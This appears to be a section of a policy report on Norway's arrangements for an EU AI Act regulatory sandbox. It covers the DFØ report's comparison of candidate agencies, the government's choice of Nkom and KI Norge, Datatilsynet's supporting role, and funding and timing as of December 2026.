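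A single national scheme cannot show how to keep some thirty countries consistent. If anything, the Norwegian reports illustrate how national authorities can reach different answers when they interpret a European law case by case and seldom refer to each other's work. Datatilsynet belongs to a European network of sandboxes with the British and French data protection authorities, but sharing experience there does not oblige them to reach the same conclusions.

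The implementing regulation goes further, with common criteria, shared templates and mutual recognition of results. Member states also agreed in December 2026 on a recommendation setting out common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's proposal for it could simplify regulation from the bottom up and help build a shared European culture of innovation.

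Authorities can learn from each other's exit reports only if the reports are in a language they understand. Under the recitals, published reports should be in an official language of the EU institutions, preferably one that many providers in other countries understand. Norwegian is not an official EU language, but Datatilsynet already publishes English translations of its sandbox reports.

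## Which Norwegian authority will run the AI Act sandbox, and why?

The government has chosen KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a new national AI centre inside the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, to run the AI Act sandbox. The communications authority, Nkom, will coordinate supervision under the Act. Datatilsynet has neither role but must help with the new sandbox. Norway still has no AI law, so the arrangement does not yet have a full legal basis.

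Coordinating supervision under the AI Act is a separate job from running the sandbox. At least twelve existing Norwegian supervisors, from the Labour Inspection Authority to the Maritime Authority, will get new duties under the Act, according to *Governance structure for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a report by the Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ). One authority has to coordinate the others. It acts as Norway's contact point for the EU, helps the other supervisors interpret the Act consistently, and takes on cases that belong to none of them. It also has to make sure that Norway gets a sandbox, but another agency can run it. Arguments against making Datatilsynet the coordinator therefore don't necessarily apply to giving it the sandbox.

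### The DFØ report

In 2024 the government asked DFØ to recommend how Norway should enforce the Act. Digdir helped interpret the Act and talked to other countries, although it was one of the candidates. DFØ alone was responsible for the conclusions, which did not favour Digdir.

DFØ studied documents and interviewed people from supervisory bodies, industry, local government and other groups. Some interviewees knew little about AI or the Act, and relatively few had a clear idea of how Norway should organise supervision. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the agencies' reputations than of which one would do the job best.

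The report compares a new body, Datatilsynet, Digdir and Nkom as possible coordinators. The six criteria are how well each would serve the Act's purposes, its independence from political control, possible conflicts with its other roles, its expertise, the cost, and how feasible and adaptable the arrangement would be.

A new body, the option Spain had chosen, could have been designed for the job and would have had no older tasks to protect. But nobody knew how much supervision there would be or what skills it would require, and nine out of ten state agencies that tried to recruit IT specialists in 2023 had problems. The government would also have had to decide where in Norway to put it, which is usually difficult. DFØ advised against creating a new body, as a working group from several ministries had done earlier.

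Digdir had about 380 employees and a lot of technical knowledge, and already advised public bodies on AI. But its only supervisory experience was checking that websites and other digital services were accessible to everyone. DFØ also saw two conflicts of interest. Digdir supplies digital services to the rest of the public sector, and as these come to include AI, it would have to follow the rules whose enforcement it coordinated. It also has to promote digitalisation, so companies and citizens might doubt that it would weigh innovation fairly against other concerns. Denmark still gave the coordinating role to its equivalent agency, but that agency already did more supervision than Digdir.

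Nkom had about 170 employees, most of them in the small southern town of Lillesand. It checks that radio and telecoms equipment on the market meets European requirements, and the AI Act builds on the same framework of product rules, so in principle it could start supervising as soon as it got the job. But it had little contact with organisations that use AI, particularly municipalities. It had just become responsible for supervising data centres and was a candidate to coordinate the EU's Digital Services Act. It might also find it hard to hire enough specialists in Lillesand. DFØ also had the impression that Nkom knew little about sandboxes, apart from a Nordic telecoms project that was developing one with a "traffic light" system.

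### Why not Datatilsynet?

DFØ thought Datatilsynet had much of what a sandbox needs, including extensive expertise in sandboxes built up since 2021. It expected most of the method to carry over to an AI Act sandbox, even though that sandbox would have a broader scope. However, DFØ repeated the 2023 evaluation's criticism that Datatilsynet lacked technical expertise.

Datatilsynet had some practical weaknesses as a coordinator. It had about 60 full-time posts, was chronically short of resources according to its own annual report, and had little experience of product safety. But DFØ's main objection was that companies might not see it as neutral. Interviewees, especially from industry but also from the health sector and other public bodies, questioned whether a regulator known for defending privacy could supervise products under a law that is also meant to promote innovation. The ministry's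 standing instructions describe Datatilsynet as having an ombud's role and require it to take part in public debate about privacy. Some interviewees feared that it would therefore give privacy more weight than interests such as public health or innovation.

DFØ argued that such doubts could undermine trust in the supervisor, "justified or not". Datatilsynet might have to spend resources proving to companies that it was unbiased.

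The same report contains several counter-arguments. The AI Act names data protection authorities as possible supervisors of AI in law enforcement, border control and the courts, so EU lawmakers evidently saw no problem with combining the roles there. Some EU countries were also considering their data protection authorities for the national role. Datatilsynet already has to weigh privacy against other interests, because Norwegian law allows exceptions to the data protection rules. It also dislikes the word "ombud" and has toned down its ombud role in recent years. Some interviewees thought Datatilsynet would find it difficult to both advise and supervise companies, but DFØ didn't count this against it because every supervisor has the same problem.

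These points suggest that Datatilsynet could be neutral, but not that companies would believe it was. The evidence that companies would doubt its neutrality is fairly thin, because it consists of interviewees' impressions. Companies had also been willing to apply to its sandbox, though the firms that distrusted it most presumably never did.

Datatilsynet is independent by law, and the ministry cannot instruct it in individual data protection cases, while Nkom and Digdir are subject to political control in most of their work. DFØ did not consider this a great advantage for Datatilsynet, because it thought that the AI Act required less independence than the GDPR does and that the ministry might need to set priorities for AI supervision.

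DFØ treated supervision as the core of the coordinator's role, which was partly why it recommended Nkom. It expected guidance to take up most of the time in the first few years and supervision to grow later, much as Datatilsynet had put guidance first when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Digdir and Datatilsynet were both stronger than Nkom at general guidance, so a choice based on the early years might have favoured one of them. DFØ said none of the four options was ideal and wanted Norway to reconsider the arrangement after three to five years.

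DFØ recommended that Nkom, Digdir and Datatilsynet set up and run the sandbox together, as groups of agencies in Denmark and Sweden were planning to do. The AI Act and the GDPR will sometimes conflict, and DFØ thought that working through such cases together would help the agencies learn from each other and give companies more consistent advice. It also proposed a user board on which municipalities, consumers, small businesses and others could say what help they needed. If the three agencies could not cooperate in this way, Nkom could hire, buy or borrow enough expertise to handle guidance alone.

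### What the government decided

The government followed the advice on who should coordinate. In a press release of 26 March 2025, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, Karianne Tung, the Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance, announced that Nkom would coordinate supervision and be the contact point for the EU. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, would handle accreditation under the Act.

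The same press release introduced KI Norge, which would promote responsible AI, give advice, and connect public bodies, companies and researchers. Tung described the sandbox as a central tool in this work. Norwegian businesses would be able to develop and train AI systems there in a safe environment, which would particularly benefit start-ups and smaller firms.

Tung did not say why KI Norge was a better host than Datatilsynet. But the goals in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's announcement were greater competitiveness and more opportunities for Norwegian AI systems. This suggests that the government saw the sandbox mainly as a way to promote innovation, which is closer to Digdir's usual work than to the two supervisors' work. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the government thought Datatilsynet had run its own sandbox badly.

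The conflicts of interest that DFØ saw in Digdir matter less with Nkom as the coordinator, but they remain because an AI Act sandbox also involves some supervision. Somebody must be able to stop a dangerous test and write an exit report that other authorities can trust. Digdir would also have a conflict of interest if it wanted to bring one of its own AI services into a sandbox it hosts.

The details followed on 27 June 2025. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), the ministry's letter to Datatilsynet, places the sandbox in KI Norge but requires the three agencies to establish, run and develop it under a formal cooperation. The result is fairly close to the joint sandbox that DFØ had proposed, except that one agency is now the host. The ministry divided the work as follows:

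- Digdir hosts the sandbox and leads the working group that plans it. Under Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), the parallel letter to Digdir, it also had to have KI Norge running from August 2026.
- Nkom gives guidance on the AI Act and has to make sure that Norwegian authorities apply it consistently. It also leads the work on deciding which agency should give what guidance.
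- Datatilsynet takes part in sandbox projects that involve personal data, and monitors that part of them. It remains responsible for supervision and guidance under the GDPR.

The ministry did not decide who would have the final say in a project. It asked the agencies to propose a decision-making structure that included all three, with a final version due by 14 November 2025, and encouraged them to sign a cooperation agreement.

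Datatilsynet may have to join most of the projects because AI systems often use personal data, as the ministry pointed out in the same letter. Participants have good reason to want it there, because its active involvement could protect them from GDPR fines. But DFØ had warned that Datatilsynet would need more resources for any new AI tasks, and the letter provides no extra money.

### The consultation on the draft law

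The ministry sent out a draft AI law for comment on 30 June 2025. According to Nkom's response, it particularly wanted views on how to divide responsibility between the coordinator and the sector authorities, and on whether the draft made supervisors independent enough. Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act* records that Datatilsynet submitted its response on 29 September.

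The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), welcomed the plan to introduce the rules quickly but insisted that both the market surveillance authority and the appeals body must be independent. It also wanted the ministry to promptly name the supervisors and the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Anyone who agrees with the council about independence has a reason to prefer Datatilsynet to Nkom as coordinator, unless the law better protects Nkom's AI work from ministerial interference.

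### The position in December 2026

Tung launched KI Norge in June 2026. Its director is Hans Christian Holte, a former head of the welfare agency, NAV. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, Tung said that KI Norge would help organisations that want to use AI but do not know whether they are allowed to, do not know where to start or cannot afford consultants. Many of these organisations would be buyers of AI, and the sandbox is not designed for buyers, so KI Norge will have to help them in other ways. In November it announced that it would use Digital Norway's existing course platform, beginning with a short guide to buying AI.

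The government had planned for the law to take effect from late summer 2026, but in August Tung told the news agency NTB that the aim was now to present a bill in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). That timing depended partly on negotiations with the EU about adapting the Act for the EEA. The Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement, and the Norwegian parliament's information service thought it was still unclear when it would be.

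The government opened a consultation on the EU's July amendments on 30 October (Teige, 2026, *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*). Torgeir Micaelsen, who had by then become minister, said the changes would simplify requirements and create more opportunities to test products. The consultation does not change any Norwegian rules. If the bill arrives in spring, parliament will have little time to pass it before the EU's sandbox deadline in August 2027, although that deadline does not bind Norway until the Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement.

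Norwegian companies whose AI systems are for use in the EU must follow the Act there despite the delay in Norway, so they would probably benefit most from an early sandbox. The Commission encourages early pilots, but there is no public sign that Norway has started one. A pilot could give companies useful advice but could hardly protect them from fines, since Norway has no fines under the AI Act to waive and authorities in EU countries would presumably not have to honour a Norwegian promise.

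Money could be another constraint. Ruud (2026) reports in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* that the government has proposed NOK 45.1 million for KI Norge in 2027, including an increase of NOK 30 million for work on AI safety. KI Norge would use the increase partly to evaluate AI models and advise on which purposes they suit. Ruud, who runs the company PowerAI, thinks this is a lot to ask of what Holte himself calls a small organisation, and wonders who there will have the expertise to judge the models.

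That would leave about NOK 15 million for everything else KI Norge does, including the sandbox, unless Digdir adds money or staff. By comparison, Datatilsynet's sandbox, which has no test platform, received NOK 7 million from five ministries in 2023. The safety money might still help the sandbox indirectly if KI Norge recruits people who can test models, since they could supply the technical expertise that Datatilsynet's projects often lacked.

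Datatilsynet's own sandbox looks likely to continue. In its June 2025 letter, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet mentioned it as an existing scheme for privacy-friendly innovation and did not suggest closing it. The sandbox has permanent funding, and the EU rules allow Norway to have both it and an AI Act sandbox. Datatilsynet would then have to staff its own sandbox, which has only one permanent employee, and help staff the other.
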